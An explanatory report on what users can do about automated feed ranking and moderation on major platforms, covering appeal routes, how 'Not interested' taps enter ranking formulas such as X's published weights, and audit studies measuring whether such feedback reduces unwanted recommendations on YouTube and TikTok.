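# Feed controls and appeals on large platforms: what users can do about automated ranking and moderation, and what the evidence shows

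## What can users do about what a platform shows, hides or removes?

Large social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X carry far more posts than anyone could read or their staff could check, so automated systems do most of the sorting. Ranking software scores the posts a person might see and puts them in order, which determines what appears in that person's feed. Moderation is how a platform enforces its rules. The platform can remove a post, label it, demote it, stop it from earning money, or suspend the account behind it. Leaving a reported post up is also a moderation decision.

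Demotion is a form of moderation that works through ranking. The platform leaves the post or account up but shows it to people less often. Users call this "shadow banning" when the platform does not tell them about it, and disputes over lost reach raise their own difficulties.

Users who object to what a platform shows, hides or removes can try to change their own feed or ask for a review of a decision. Platforms offer these remedies very unevenly, and which one helps depends a good deal on who the user is and what they object to.

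### The viewer, the poster and the person who reports

One night in February 2025, Instagram recommended a video of two men in a brutal fight to a 19-year-old user. He scrolled quickly past it, but the feed kept showing him increasingly graphic fights, he told CBS News. On 26 February, users around the world reported the same thing. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, apologised and said it had fixed an error. A fault on that scale is not ordinary ranking, but other users told CBS News that Instagram had shown them unwanted violence both before and after that day.

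Platforms infer implicit signals from behaviour, such as scrolling past a video, while users give explicit signals on purpose, such as by tapping "Not interested". YouTube lists both implicit signals (watch and search history) and explicit signals (likes, dislikes and "Not interested" taps) among the main inputs to its recommendations.

Besides scrolling, the young man could have used Instagram's "sensitive content control", which has been available since 2022 with the settings "less", "standard" and "more". There is no setting for "none", and the control affects only posts that Instagram's automated system has flagged as sensitive. CBS News looked at about 40 heavily flagged accounts and found many unflagged clips next to flagged ones with nearly the same content. On the same day in April 2025, one account posted a video of a person hit by a car in a crosswalk and another of a person thrown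 from a car on a highway. Instagram put a warning only on the crosswalk video.

In October and November 2024, fifteen users from eleven countries posted about breast cancer on Facebook and Instagram. Six posts had drawings of symptoms and urged readers to examine themselves, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four had photographs with captions about someone's illness. Meta removed all fifteen under its rule against adult nudity, although the same rule allows visible nipples in a medical or health context. The users appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. According to the Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025), Meta reviewed the posts again after the Board raised them, concluded that none broke the rule, and restored them all.

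Meta had made a decision about each of these posts under a written rule with a written exception, so the posters could argue that the exception applied. The viewer also had a rule in his favor, since Meta told CBS News that its policy is not to recommend violent content. But feeds rarely give viewers a way to invoke such a rule.

The third person who may object to a moderation decision is the one who reported the post. They may disagree with the decision or never learn what it was. *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025), a study of the accessibility of moderation tools on Facebook and X, found that people often could not locate the result of a report or learn what standard the platform had applied. Facebook has a page for tracking reports, the Support Inbox, but it often wasn't where Facebook's own help pages said it was, and only a search for the exact keyword led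 to it. X had no obvious way to follow a report at the time of the study.

Reporting a post takes some work. In *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of teenagers' privacy and safety settings on four platforms, every completed report went through a series of screens about the reason for it. Instagram then asked whether the person still wanted to see the post, which could stay in view until they answered. The participants used research accounts and reported harmless posts, so the study shows how the apps respond on screen but not how the companies judge real reports.

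### Immediate action and procedural recourse

A user who reports a post on Instagram is asking the company to judge it, while the extra question that follows concerns what that user sees. This distinction applies to all these tools. *Behind the Feed* (Guo and Wei, 2026) likewise separates interface elements that let a user act at once, such as "see less" buttons and interest settings, from those that lead to procedural recourse.

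An immediate action is a step meant to change the user's own feed at once, without anyone reviewing a decision. Procedural recourse is a way for a user to ask the platform, or an outside body, to review a decision and reverse it if it was wrong.

YouTube has both feed controls and appeals, so the two are easy to compare. A viewer who does not want a recommended video can open the menu next to its title, tap "Not interested", and add that they have already watched it or do not like it. They can also choose "Don't recommend channel" to cover a whole channel. No one at the company reviews these requests. They go into the recommendation system as one signal among many, and do not change anyone else's feed. YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* states only that this feedback "may be used to tune your recommendations". The viewer sees a confirmation on the screen, but can judge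 the effect only by looking at their feed the next time they open it. They can later delete the stored feedback from their Google account.

Some immediate actions have a more certain effect, which users know beforehand and can see for themselves. If viewers turn off and delete their YouTube watch history, the home page stops showing video recommendations.

An appeal challenges a decision the platform has already made. When YouTube removes a video for breaking its rules, the creator has 30 days to appeal. A senior reviewer who did not make the original decision then upholds or reverses it, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, and the creator gets the result by email. If YouTube finds that the video followed the rules, it restores the video and removes the strike, a formal penalty, from the channel, as YouTube's *Appeal a Community Guidelines strike or video removal* explains. The video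 is then available to all viewers again, but ranking still affects how widely it is shown.

YouTube's description is close to the best case. Meta has told the Oversight Board that a human reviewer handles appeals against nudity removals except when the company is short of capacity. The Board had recommended that users always be able to get human review when an automated system removes a post under the nudity rule, but Meta declined. The Board thinks accuracy might improve if Meta accepted the recommendation, because the fifteen breast cancer posts clearly fell within the exception.

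Users whose accounts are suspended can fare worse. *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports on Jasmine Ault of Toronto, who says Meta permanently shut down her Facebook and Instagram accounts without warning. She says she lost 20 years of memories on Facebook and has been able to talk only to AI chatbots. This is one woman's story, although other outlets have reported similar ones from the United States. It does show why a way to contact the platform is of little use unless it reaches a person with the power to change the decision.

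In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives both the poster and the person who reported a post at least six months to complain to the platform after they learn of its decision, according to the text reproduced on the website of the law firm Hannes Snellman.

People who study automated decisions in hiring and lending often use "recourse" in a special sense. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reserve "recourse" for changing a future decision and "contestability" for revoking a past one. Suppose software rejects a job applicant. If she learns that one more internship would have got her an interview, she has recourse in their sense, because she can find an internship. If she learns that she would have got the interview had she been white, she has a basis for contesting the rejection. They use "revoking" to cover several remedies,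 including review, correction and a rerun of the procedure, and the applicant's information need only be strong enough to prompt a review. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, draw much the same distinction. In their account, recourse assumes the decision is valid, while contestability presumes it may be wrong.

By that usage, a poster who crops a photograph and uploads it again is using recourse, and one who appeals is contesting. This report instead uses the terms as Guo and Wei do. "Procedural recourse" covers appeals, complaints, outside dispute bodies and courts, which all deal with a decision already made. "Contestability" is the degree to which someone can challenge a decision, on stated grounds, before a person or body able to change it. Contestability would be low for Ault's accounts even if she knew exactly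 which rule Meta thought she had broken.

Immediate action loosely resembles recourse in Huang and Grote's sense, since both aim to change future results. But their rejected applicant accepts the decision and changes herself to suit it, while a viewer who taps "see less" thinks the feed is wrong for them and expects the software to change. That seems sensible for a feed. Much of ranking is a guess at what one person wants, and that person is the best available authority on it, so a reviewer can add little.

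Feed controls don't help users whose complaint is about what other people see. A school counsellor in Utah told CBS News that fourth graders were joking about violent videos they had seen. Changing the controls on his own phone would not have altered the children's feeds. He could have reported the videos, but Meta would then have decided whether they broke its rules.

An objection of that second sort needs grounds. In work on contestability, Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reconsider by its own standards: evidence that equally well-supported models disagree about the person, that the decision rested on wrong information, or that it left out a fact that would have overturned it. They have loans and accusations of exam cheating in mind, but the breast cancer posts closely fit the third kind. The captions and drawings showed the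 medical context, which was decisive under Meta's own rule, and Meta overlooked it in its original decisions.

### How often apps offer each route

Guo and Wei searched the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn for what they call transparency cues. These are interface elements that refer to an outcome of ranking, advertising or governance (their term for moderation and related integrity measures) and give a reason or source, a path to more information, or something the user can do. They looked at the feeds, the settings, and the menus and information panels attached to posts and advertisements, and followed links from these to help and policy pages. For each cue, they saved screenshots and the full path to it, then coded its form, its content and the power it gave the user.

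The result was 210 elements, or 74 distinct types once they had merged duplicates. More than half concerned ranking.

| What the element concerns | Elements | Visible beside the post or ad | Links to a history, log or public archive | Gives a route to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | none |
| Governance | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |
| All | 210 | 18% | 14% | 5% |

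Most ways to contest a platform's decisions therefore apply to rule enforcement, and almost none apply to ranking. This gap is partly unavoidable, because a feed's order changes every time someone opens it and an appeal against each order would be unworkable. That reasoning is weaker for a poster whose audience has collapsed, who may have a single identifiable change to complain about.

Immediate actions were more common. Of the 210 elements, 29% let users act on a piece of content, such as by hiding it or asking to see less like it, and 11% let them change their preferences, but 55% allowed no direct action. Only 9% of all elements stated the scope or duration of an effect, and 86% of those that allowed some action had no such statement. A user who taps "see less" under a fight video usually cannot tell whether the request covers that video, that account or fights in general, or how long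 it will last.

Distance matters too. Guo and Wei counted the steps from the feed to the first screen that explained, disclosed or offered something:

- a label beside the post or advertisement: 0 steps
- a post's overflow menu (the three dots) or an information panel: a median of 2
- a settings page or dashboard: a median of 4
- a help or policy page: a median of 5

About half of the elements were in overflow menus or information panels, and a quarter were in settings. These figures understate the effort needed to complete a task, because the count stops at the first relevant screen. Someone reporting a post, for example, still has to answer questions about the reason for the report.

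Guo and Wei use the term "compliance by displacement" for the overall pattern, in which a platform can provide explanations and controls but put them where people are unlikely to come across them. The counts support the claim about placement, but the study did not measure what users understand or do, including whether they give up after two or four taps. It also could not check whether the explanations on screen are true.

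The percentages are shares of interface elements, so the 2% for ranking does not mean that users can contest 2% of ranking decisions. The governance figure is based on 29 elements, so coding one differently would change it by about three percentage points. That figure may also be too low, because some appeal routes appear only after a platform has acted against someone, and a tour of the app's menus would miss them. When YouTube removes a playlist or thumbnail, for instance, the appeal form comes in the email announcing the removal.

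Guo and Wei treat their numbers as snapshots. Platforms keep changing their interfaces, test different versions at the same time, and show different things depending on region, device and account type. The large contrasts, such as the one between ranking and governance, are therefore more reliable than the exact figures.

### What would count as influence

Counting buttons and forms can show that a channel exists and how far it is from the feed, but not whether it gives users any real say. Four questions help assess each control and appeal route: does it exist, do people use it, does it change the outcome, and does the change last?

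A feed control or appeal process can be easy to reach without being well known, effective or lasting in its effects. A "see less" button may be two taps away, but the people it could help may not know about it. If they do use it, their feed may stay the same or improve for only a week. Similarly, everyone may be able to appeal a decision but get the same refusal each time.

The last question is the easiest to forget, particularly with appeals, where a reversal looks final. In one of its earliest decisions, the Oversight Board overturned the removal of an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms. In *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, Meta acknowledges that its automated systems had taken that post down. Meta then improved its detection software, and the changes have been in place since July 2021. Meta reported that in four weeks of spring 2023 the changes sent to human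 review an additional 1,000 pieces of content that it would previously have removed. In the autumn of 2024 Meta nonetheless took down the fifteen posts, and the people who had posted them had to appeal on much the same grounds as in the earlier case.

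## What happens inside a ranking system when someone taps "Not interested"?

The effect of a tap on "Not interested" depends on where it enters the platform's ranking system. Most large platforms build a feed in broadly the same way. They gather posts the user might want to see, predict how the user would react to each one, combine those predictions into a score, and filter out posts that fail certain checks. Meta describes these steps in public documents called system cards, and X has published much of its code. The biggest omission in both is how much a single tap changes the predictions.

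### From thousands of posts to one feed

The posts that could appear in a feed are called candidates. For the main Facebook feed, they come from the user's friends, groups and followed pages. A lightweight model picks about 500 of the most relevant, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. Facebook also suggests posts from elsewhere. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, these suggestions exclude anything that breaks Facebook's content rules or its stricter guidelines for recommendations.

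Posts from strangers are harder to gather because there are so many of them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the standard method. One neural network turns each user into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. The system compares the two lists, typically by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, and retrieves the posts with the highest totals. The code X released in January 2026 combines both sources. A component called Thunder supplies posts from accounts the user follows, and one called Phoenix searches everyone else's.

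A model then predicts how the user would react to each candidate. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists 15 reactions in X's January code. Eleven count in a post's favour, such as liking it, replying or spending time on it. The other four are tapping "Not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. Instagram's list, in Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* (updated in June 2026), includes the chances that someone will turn on a video's sound, open the author's profile or scroll to the next post. It also includes a language model's estimate of how informative the post is.

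To turn these predictions into one number, the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)

In X's code, signs of dislike have negative weights, so a post loses points if the model predicts that the user will reject it. Meta's system cards list predictions without their weights and state only that posts with higher predicted value appear higher in the feed. Instagram probably does something similar to X, but that is an inference.

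Filters can act both before and after scoring. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the older version of X's code, last updated in September 2025. That version gathered about 1,700 posts and, before scoring them, removed duplicates, posts the viewer had already seen and posts more than 48 hours old. After scoring, it could remove posts that X's AI model, Grok, had labelled as spam, gore, violence or adult content. The newer code selects 50 posts but shows only 35, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside reading of the August 2026 release. It selects extra posts because later checks may remove some.

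X also adjusts scores after the sum. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. If one author has several posts among the candidates, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. Because these adjustments can move a post down the feed regardless of what the user tapped, people can't easily tell what their own feedback did.

### A worked example

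Suppose a platform predicts only three reactions. A like has a weight of 1, watching to the end has a weight of 2, and a negative reaction has a weight of −20. (All the numbers here are invented.) For one viewer and a video of a fight, the model predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 40% chance of a full watch and a 1% chance of a negative reaction. The score is 0.10 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.01 × (−20) = 0.70.

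The viewer taps "Not interested" on that video. Two other fight videos among the candidates would also have scored 0.70. One is nearly identical to the first, and the other only shares its topic.

| Video | Like | Full watch | Negative reaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either fight video, before the tap | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Near-identical clip, after the tap | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
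| Other fight video, after the tap | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.015 | 0.60 |

A cooking video with a score of 0.50 had ranked below both fight videos. It now ranks above the near-identical clip but still below the other fight video, so to the viewer the button seems to have only partly worked. The cooking video would have ranked first only if the predicted chance of a negative reaction to the other fight video had risen above 2%.

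Tapping "Not interested" affects the order only by changing a prediction used in this sum. The change is largest for videos that the model treats as most similar to the rejected one.

### Where the tap enters

A filter has the most certain effect because it removes a post whatever its score. When someone hides a post on Instagram, they never see that post again. Meta states that if they tap "Not interested", the system also "will no longer show you posts from that author", so a user who disliked one post could lose an author they otherwise enjoy. YouTube has a separate button for this, "Don't recommend channel". Meta promises only that Instagram's system "will attempt to demote" similar posts by other people, and it does not define "similar".

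A tap can also become an input to the ranking model. X's model uses the user's engagement history to rank candidate posts, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that recent behaviour also affects which posts the system retrieves. If the history includes the tap, the predictions can change without any retraining. A quick shift like the one in the worked example would most likely happen this way. X's help page, *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*, tells users that they can influence the feed by reporting content they are not interested in, but it does not explain how those reports change the feed.

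Even a quick shift in ranking may not show up at once. X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so the system can safely reuse the scores. It stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and can use them when the user refreshes, if at least 500 are available. Someone who taps "Not interested" and refreshes straight away may see posts ranked by scores from before the tap, unless X clears the store.

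Finally, the tap can serve as training data. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a loop in which the system chooses what people see and their reactions are used to train the next model. X and Meta do not say whether each tap is used for training, but X almost certainly trains on "Not interested" taps, because a model can hardly learn to predict them without records of past ones. In training, the tap is pooled with many other users' records and may slightly alter the predictions for others with similar histories, though it removes nothing from their feeds.

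Many recommenders learn mainly by predicting what a user will enjoy next, so they don't automatically learn from rejections. In a 2023 RecSys paper, *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, Yueqi Wang and colleagues at Google, which owns YouTube, changed the training objective to also penalise the model for recommending items that users had rejected. They applied the change at the retrieval stage, where it can keep unwanted posts from becoming candidates at all. *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns* (2025) presents a model that contrasts the sequence of items a user accepted with the sequence they rejected. These papers show that engineers can build a recommender that learns from rejection, but they are not evidence of what YouTube runs today.

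### What X's weights show

For a long time, outsiders could see that X's formula penalised predicted dislike, but often not by how much. When X, then Twitter, first released code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that predicted negative feedback was weighted heavily. It concluded that people could improve their feeds by spending some time teaching the system what they did not want. But in the 2025 version, Bekavac and Mayer found 30 weights that all defaulted to zero because X kept the real values outside the released code, so they could see which reactions the system predicted but not which ones it rewarded.

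X added its working weights to the newer code on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"). X said it wanted people to be able to work out "why they see particular content", Social Media Today reported. X has since changed some of the weights several times. The later values below come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, in which Mick, a commentator, interprets a release made after 24 November. Mick is also the source for the August value of "Not interested", and the other August values come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

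| Predicted reaction | August 2026 | After 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

The weight for "Not interested" is 78.7 times as large as the weight for a like (55.72 versus 0.708), so a 1% predicted chance of "Not interested" lowers a post's score about as much as a 79% predicted chance of a like raises it. This doesn't mean that one tap cancels 79 likes, because the weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what people have done.

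The weights are so lopsided partly because some reactions are much rarer than others. According to a comment in X's code, reported in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the weights account for this. If the model rarely predicts more than a tiny chance of a report, the report term needs a large weight to make any difference.

The weight of "Not interested" has grown by 29% since August, but the weight of a like has grown by 42%, so the penalty has fallen from about 86 likes to 79. It has risen relative to copied links and replies to mutual follows. Mick presents the latest change as an increase in the penalty, but only the proportions between weights affect the order of posts, so no one can tell from one weight alone whether X has made the button stronger.

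If the negative predictions for a post outweigh the positive ones, the August code compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero. Even a heavily penalised post can therefore stay in the pool, though it ranks below the others.

The published weights seem to conflict with X's help page *Our approach to recommendations*, which states that "no one signal is statically assigned a greater weight" than another. The two may refer to different things, since the help page discusses signals that go into the system, such as the accounts a person follows, while the weights apply to the reactions that the model predicts. Even so, a user who read only the help page would have little idea that the formula weights predicted reactions so unequally.

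The weights also don't show how far an actual tap moves a prediction. In the worked example, the result depended on whether the chance of a negative reaction rose to 0.03 or only to 0.015. In a real system, that change depends on what the model has learned and on the rest of the user's history. Tests on live accounts can measure the combined effect from outside. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) found that repeated use of YouTube's "Not interested" button removed 88% of a topic's recommendations on average.

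### Why behaviour can outweigh a tap

People react to nearly every post they see, if only by scrolling on, but they rarely tap "Not interested". Suppose the viewer in the worked example later watches a few more fight videos to the end, perhaps out of morbid curiosity. The predicted chance that they will watch the other fight video in full rises from 0.40 to 0.45. That adds 0.10 to the video's score, which offsets the effect of the tap and returns the score to 0.70, even though the system still counts the tap.

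A large negative weight solves only part of this problem. It compensates for the rarity of negative reactions across all users, but it adds no evidence about any one person. If the model has hundreds of recorded views from someone and a single "Not interested" tap, the tap may hardly change its estimate.

Platforms still have reasons to rely on behaviour. De Pasquale and colleagues explain that most platforms collect data such as viewing time and searches instead of explicit ratings, so engineers train the models to predict behaviour. Recommenders also make money by increasing engagement. Meta says it wants people to see content they enjoy and find interesting, and that it uses likely engagement to find that content. Increasing engagement and showing people what they enjoy often favour the same posts, but they conflict when someone lingers over a post they dislike. The University of Michigan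 Alumni Association's *Why Social Media Algorithms Send You Posts You Don't Like* (2026) reports research on how ranking by engagement can amplify posts that clash with users' beliefs.

Instagram sometimes shows the options "Interested" and "Not interested" below a reel, and its system draws on behaviour to predict how likely the viewer would be to choose "Interested". The signals Meta lists for this prediction include the posts the person has reshared, the number of recommended posts they have seen, and how often other viewers went on to visit the author's profile. Meta lists only some of the signals, so past answers to the same question may count too.

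Skips could supply some of the missing negative evidence because they are much more common than taps, but they are ambiguous. The 19-year-old who scrolled quickly past a fight on Instagram meant to avoid violence, but a boxing fan might skip the same clip because it was badly filmed. *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation* (2023) found that the videos people skipped belonged to much the same categories as the ones they responded well to, and that treating a skip as a rejection worked poorly. It proposes treating a skip as a mismatch with one of the viewer's narrower interests.

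*Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023) describes a live test in which the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou tried learning from implicit negative signals. Fewer users reported disliking a video or asked to see fewer like it. The paper treats this drop in explicit complaints as a sign that users were more satisfied, which is plausible, since people who see fewer unwanted videos have less to complain about.

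## Do "see less" buttons change the feed, and does the change last?

Users may not notice when a ranking formula penalises posts they are likely to reject, so researchers have to record the feed itself to find out whether tapping "Not interested" changes it. Studies that did this on YouTube and TikTok found that the buttons reduced unwanted videos on both platforms, but by widely varying amounts. The 88% reduction that Liu and colleagues found on YouTube is at the high end. In an experiment on the same site a few months earlier, "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations. There is much less evidence on whether the change lasts.

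### A few taps by real users

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) describes the larger of the YouTube studies. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter. The extension recorded what YouTube recommended to them from December 2021 to June 2022. It also added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and recommendations.

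In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, a random draw determined what the button did. In four groups, it sent YouTube one of the site's own kinds of feedback: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", or an instruction to remove the video from the watch history. In the control group, it sent nothing. A sixth group had no extra button and was used for a separate test of the design. Mozilla needed the control group because people who reject a video may also stop watching others like it, and YouTube's recommendations change over time anyway. Without that group, Mozilla might have credited the buttons with changes that would have happened without them.

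Mozilla then paired each rejected video with every later recommendation to the same person. If someone rejected a vaccine-sceptic video and YouTube then recommended a cat video, a music video and another vaccine-sceptic video, that made three pairs. Mozilla called the last a "bad recommendation" because the two videos were too similar. Research assistants from the University of Exeter judged about 44,000 pairs, and a machine-learning model estimated the similarity of the rest, some 163 million in all.

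Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, a summary of the results, gives the share of bad recommendations that each kind of feedback prevented:

- "Don't recommend channel": 43%
- removing the video from the watch history: 29%
- "Dislike": 12%
- "Not interested": 11%

Even the best of the four let through more than half of the videos it might have stopped.

These percentages come from the pairs that the assistants judged, and for most of the study Mozilla picked those pairs to cover a wide range of likely similarity. The assistants marked 22% of them as bad, compared with about 2.3% of everything YouTube recommended to the control group, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*. At that rate, a person who gave no feedback would see about 23 bad recommendations in every 1,000. If the same reductions held across all recommendations, "Not interested" would lower that to about 20, a difference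 few people would notice, and "Don't recommend channel" would lower it to about 13.

"Don't recommend channel" has a more specific stated effect than the other buttons, so it is easier to check. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.1% among people whose button sent "Don't recommend channel". That is a large drop, but a user would reasonably expect zero. Some participants may have gone back to the channel through a search, which could have led YouTube to recommend it again, but Mozilla thought this was unlikely to explain every case.

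Mozilla also compared recommendations made within a week of a rejection, within four weeks, and later. The advantage of sending feedback over sending none did not change significantly over these periods. Bad recommendations did become rarer with time, perhaps because YouTube's estimate of a person's interest fades when they stop watching a subject, or because different videos become popular.

Individual users can easily get a different impression. One participant removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough, and YouTube kept recommending medical stories with nearly identical titles for the next three months. The feedback didn't stop these recommendations, but the timeline doesn't show that it worked at first and then wore off, and the averages show no sign of that pattern.

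A YouTube spokesperson objected to the study in a statement quoted by 9to5Google, saying that the platform's controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. The company also said Mozilla had not taken account of how YouTube's systems work. The first objection has some merit. Mozilla concedes that one piece of negative feedback need not suppress a whole topic, and it judged similarity broadly in some cases. One pair it published as a bad recommendation was two Fox News clips of Tucker Carlson, the first about Justin Trudeau and the second about transgender people. A viewer who rejected the first might not have minded the second. However, YouTube's reply doesn't explain why channels came back.

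Tubefilter (2022) raised two other caveats. Firefox competes with Google's Chrome, and the volunteers chose to install the extension, so they may not resemble YouTube's users in general. The random draw keeps this self-selection from biasing the comparison between groups, but the percentages may not apply to people who would never install such a tool.

### Many taps on one topic

In August 2022, Liu and colleagues tested the buttons with automated accounts instead of real viewers. In this method, called a sock-puppet audit, researchers control how each account behaves and record what the platform shows it. Of the 140 accounts, 139 completed the test.

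Each account first watched 40 videos on one of four topics, each for up to 30 minutes. It then had 40 rounds in which to use a single response, such as tapping "Not interested" on a homepage recommendation on that topic. If the homepage had no such video, the account just refreshed the page. The researchers recorded the first ten homepage recommendations before the viewing, after it, and after the 40 rounds.

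The table shows the topic's share of the homepage after the viewing and after the response. Five accounts tried each response on each topic, so each percentage is based on 50 recommendations.

| Response | Alt-right | Antitheism | Political left | Political right | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 18% → 0% | 42% → 2% | 28% → 10% | 26% → 2% | −88% |
| Delete from watch history | 20% → 0% | 32% → 24% | 30% → 0% | 24% → 4% | −77% |
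| "Don't recommend channel" | 28% → 10% | 44% → 22% | 30% → 16% | 36% → 24% | −49% |
| Dislike videos already watched | 20% → 4% | 30% → 10% | 24% → 28% | 32% → 16% | −45% |
| Watch neutral news instead | 12% → 8% | 34% → 22% | 32% → 18% | 26% → 16% | −38% |
| Dislike recommended videos | 20% → 8% | 42% → 14% | 32% → 24% | 26% → 34% | −30% |
| Only refresh the page | 20% → 22% | 32% → 38% | 20% → 34% | 32% → 42% | +32% |

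Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" produced a statistically significant fall in videos on all four topics. There was no significant change for accounts that only refreshed the page, so the topics were not fading by themselves. "Not interested" also reduced videos from channels the account had not rejected. After "Don't recommend channel", however, almost all of the remaining videos on the topic came from channels the account had not yet rejected.

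No response significantly reduced the topic's share of the recommendations YouTube lists beside a playing video. For antitheism, the share was 40% before the "Not interested" taps and 48% after them. This was a hard test, because the researchers had loaded the same video from the topic at every measurement. They suggest that the video on the screen influences the list more than anything the account has done before. An earlier audit by Tomlein and colleagues did find fewer conspiracy videos beside a playing video, but Liu and colleagues point out that it measured the list first beside a video promoting a conspiracy theory and later beside one debunking it.

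Mozilla also found that feedback had less effect on the recommendations beside a video than on those on the homepage. A user who clears a topic from the homepage can therefore still see it in the sidebar after opening a related video.

The audit does not show how long a homepage stays clean, because the researchers took their last measurement immediately after the final round and then erased each account's activity to prepare it for the next test. The audit also covered only political and religious topics, and every account connected from the same part of the United States.

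### Why the same button scored 11% and 88%

The amount of tapping is a more likely explanation for the gap than a change at YouTube, since the two studies took place within a few months of each other. The 6,147 Mozilla volunteers who rejected any videos averaged about five rejections each over as much as seven months, on whatever subjects annoyed them. An automated account could tap "Not interested" dozens of times on one topic in a few hours. Its taps also had to outweigh a history of only 40 videos, whereas many of the volunteers had probably used YouTube for years.

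The volunteers also kept using YouTube as they liked, so some may have watched videos similar to the ones they had rejected. All of them, including the control group, could still use YouTube's own feedback buttons. If the control group did so, that would narrow the difference between the groups and make every kind of feedback look weaker. Liu and colleagues raise both possibilities when comparing the studies, but they also say Mozilla's experiment was more realistic than tests with automated accounts can be.

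The studies also looked at different parts of the site. The 88% applies only to the homepage, while Mozilla's headline figures combine the homepage with the sidebar beside a playing video. In the audit, the average reduction in the sidebar after "Not interested" was 9%, too small to distinguish from chance. Combining the two places would make any overall figure much lower.

The studies also measured different things. Mozilla checked whether a recommendation resembled a particular video the person had rejected, while the audit counted every recommendation from a channel that belonged to the topic. It's unclear which measure favours the buttons overall, but the difference may help explain why the studies found different buttons most effective. Blocking a channel removes many videos that closely resemble a rejected one, because they often come from the same channel. It has less effect on a political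 topic, since dozens of other channels cover it.

That can't be the full explanation, because Mozilla found that "Don't recommend channel" was the most effective feedback even among pairs of videos from different channels. Perhaps YouTube treats blocking a channel as a strong sign of dislike in general, or perhaps people who see less of a channel watch less of that kind of video, and the system may then learn from their behaviour.

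Most plausibly, an occasional tap does little, while repeated taps on one topic can nearly clear it from the homepage, but neither study varied the number of taps. An experiment that randomly assigned real users to tap once, five times or forty times would settle much of the disagreement.

### Tapping, skipping and watching on TikTok

On TikTok, button taps compete more directly with viewing behaviour as signals, because the app shows one video at a time and learns quickly from how long people watch. Its "Not interested" button is easy to miss because users must press and hold on the video or open the "Share" menu to find it. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the button against skipping the video.

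The researchers used a technique they call cloning. They recorded the data that the mobile app sent to TikTok while one automated account watched and skipped videos. They then sent matching data on behalf of new accounts, so that TikTok treated those accounts as if they had done the same. In a check with cooking videos, the next 200 videos TikTok offered to four clones included about as many cooking videos as the original account's did, and many more than those offered to new accounts with no history. Researchers could therefore give several accounts the same history, make them behave differently, and attribute a consistent difference in their feeds to that behaviour.

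The three topics were cooking, fitness and sports betting. To build an interest, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and went through 200 videos in its "For You" feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. TikTok quickly showed more videos on the topic. Of the 200 videos, 89 were about cooking in the cooking test, 89 about betting in the betting test and 76 about fitness in the fitness test. Accounts that skipped everything saw 17 cooking videos and three each on fitness and betting.

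In the first test of negative feedback, the researchers made six clones of a cooking account. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them and two marked them "Not interested". Over the next 200 videos per account, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that watched, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used "Not interested". The 4.75% share was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no established interest in cooking.

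The accounts that tapped "Not interested" watched each cooking video first, and watching a video signals interest in it. Tapping still worked better than skipping. A person who taps without watching might get a stronger effect, but the researchers did not test this.

They then ran the full experiment five times for each topic. Both tapping and skipping made the topic less common over the course of the runs. Tapping led to significantly fewer videos on the topic than skipping in three of five runs for cooking, three of five for fitness and four of five for betting. The other five runs showed no significant difference. The advantage of tapping was less consistent than one would expect from the wide gap in the first cooking test (16% versus 4.75%).

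### When the topic comes back

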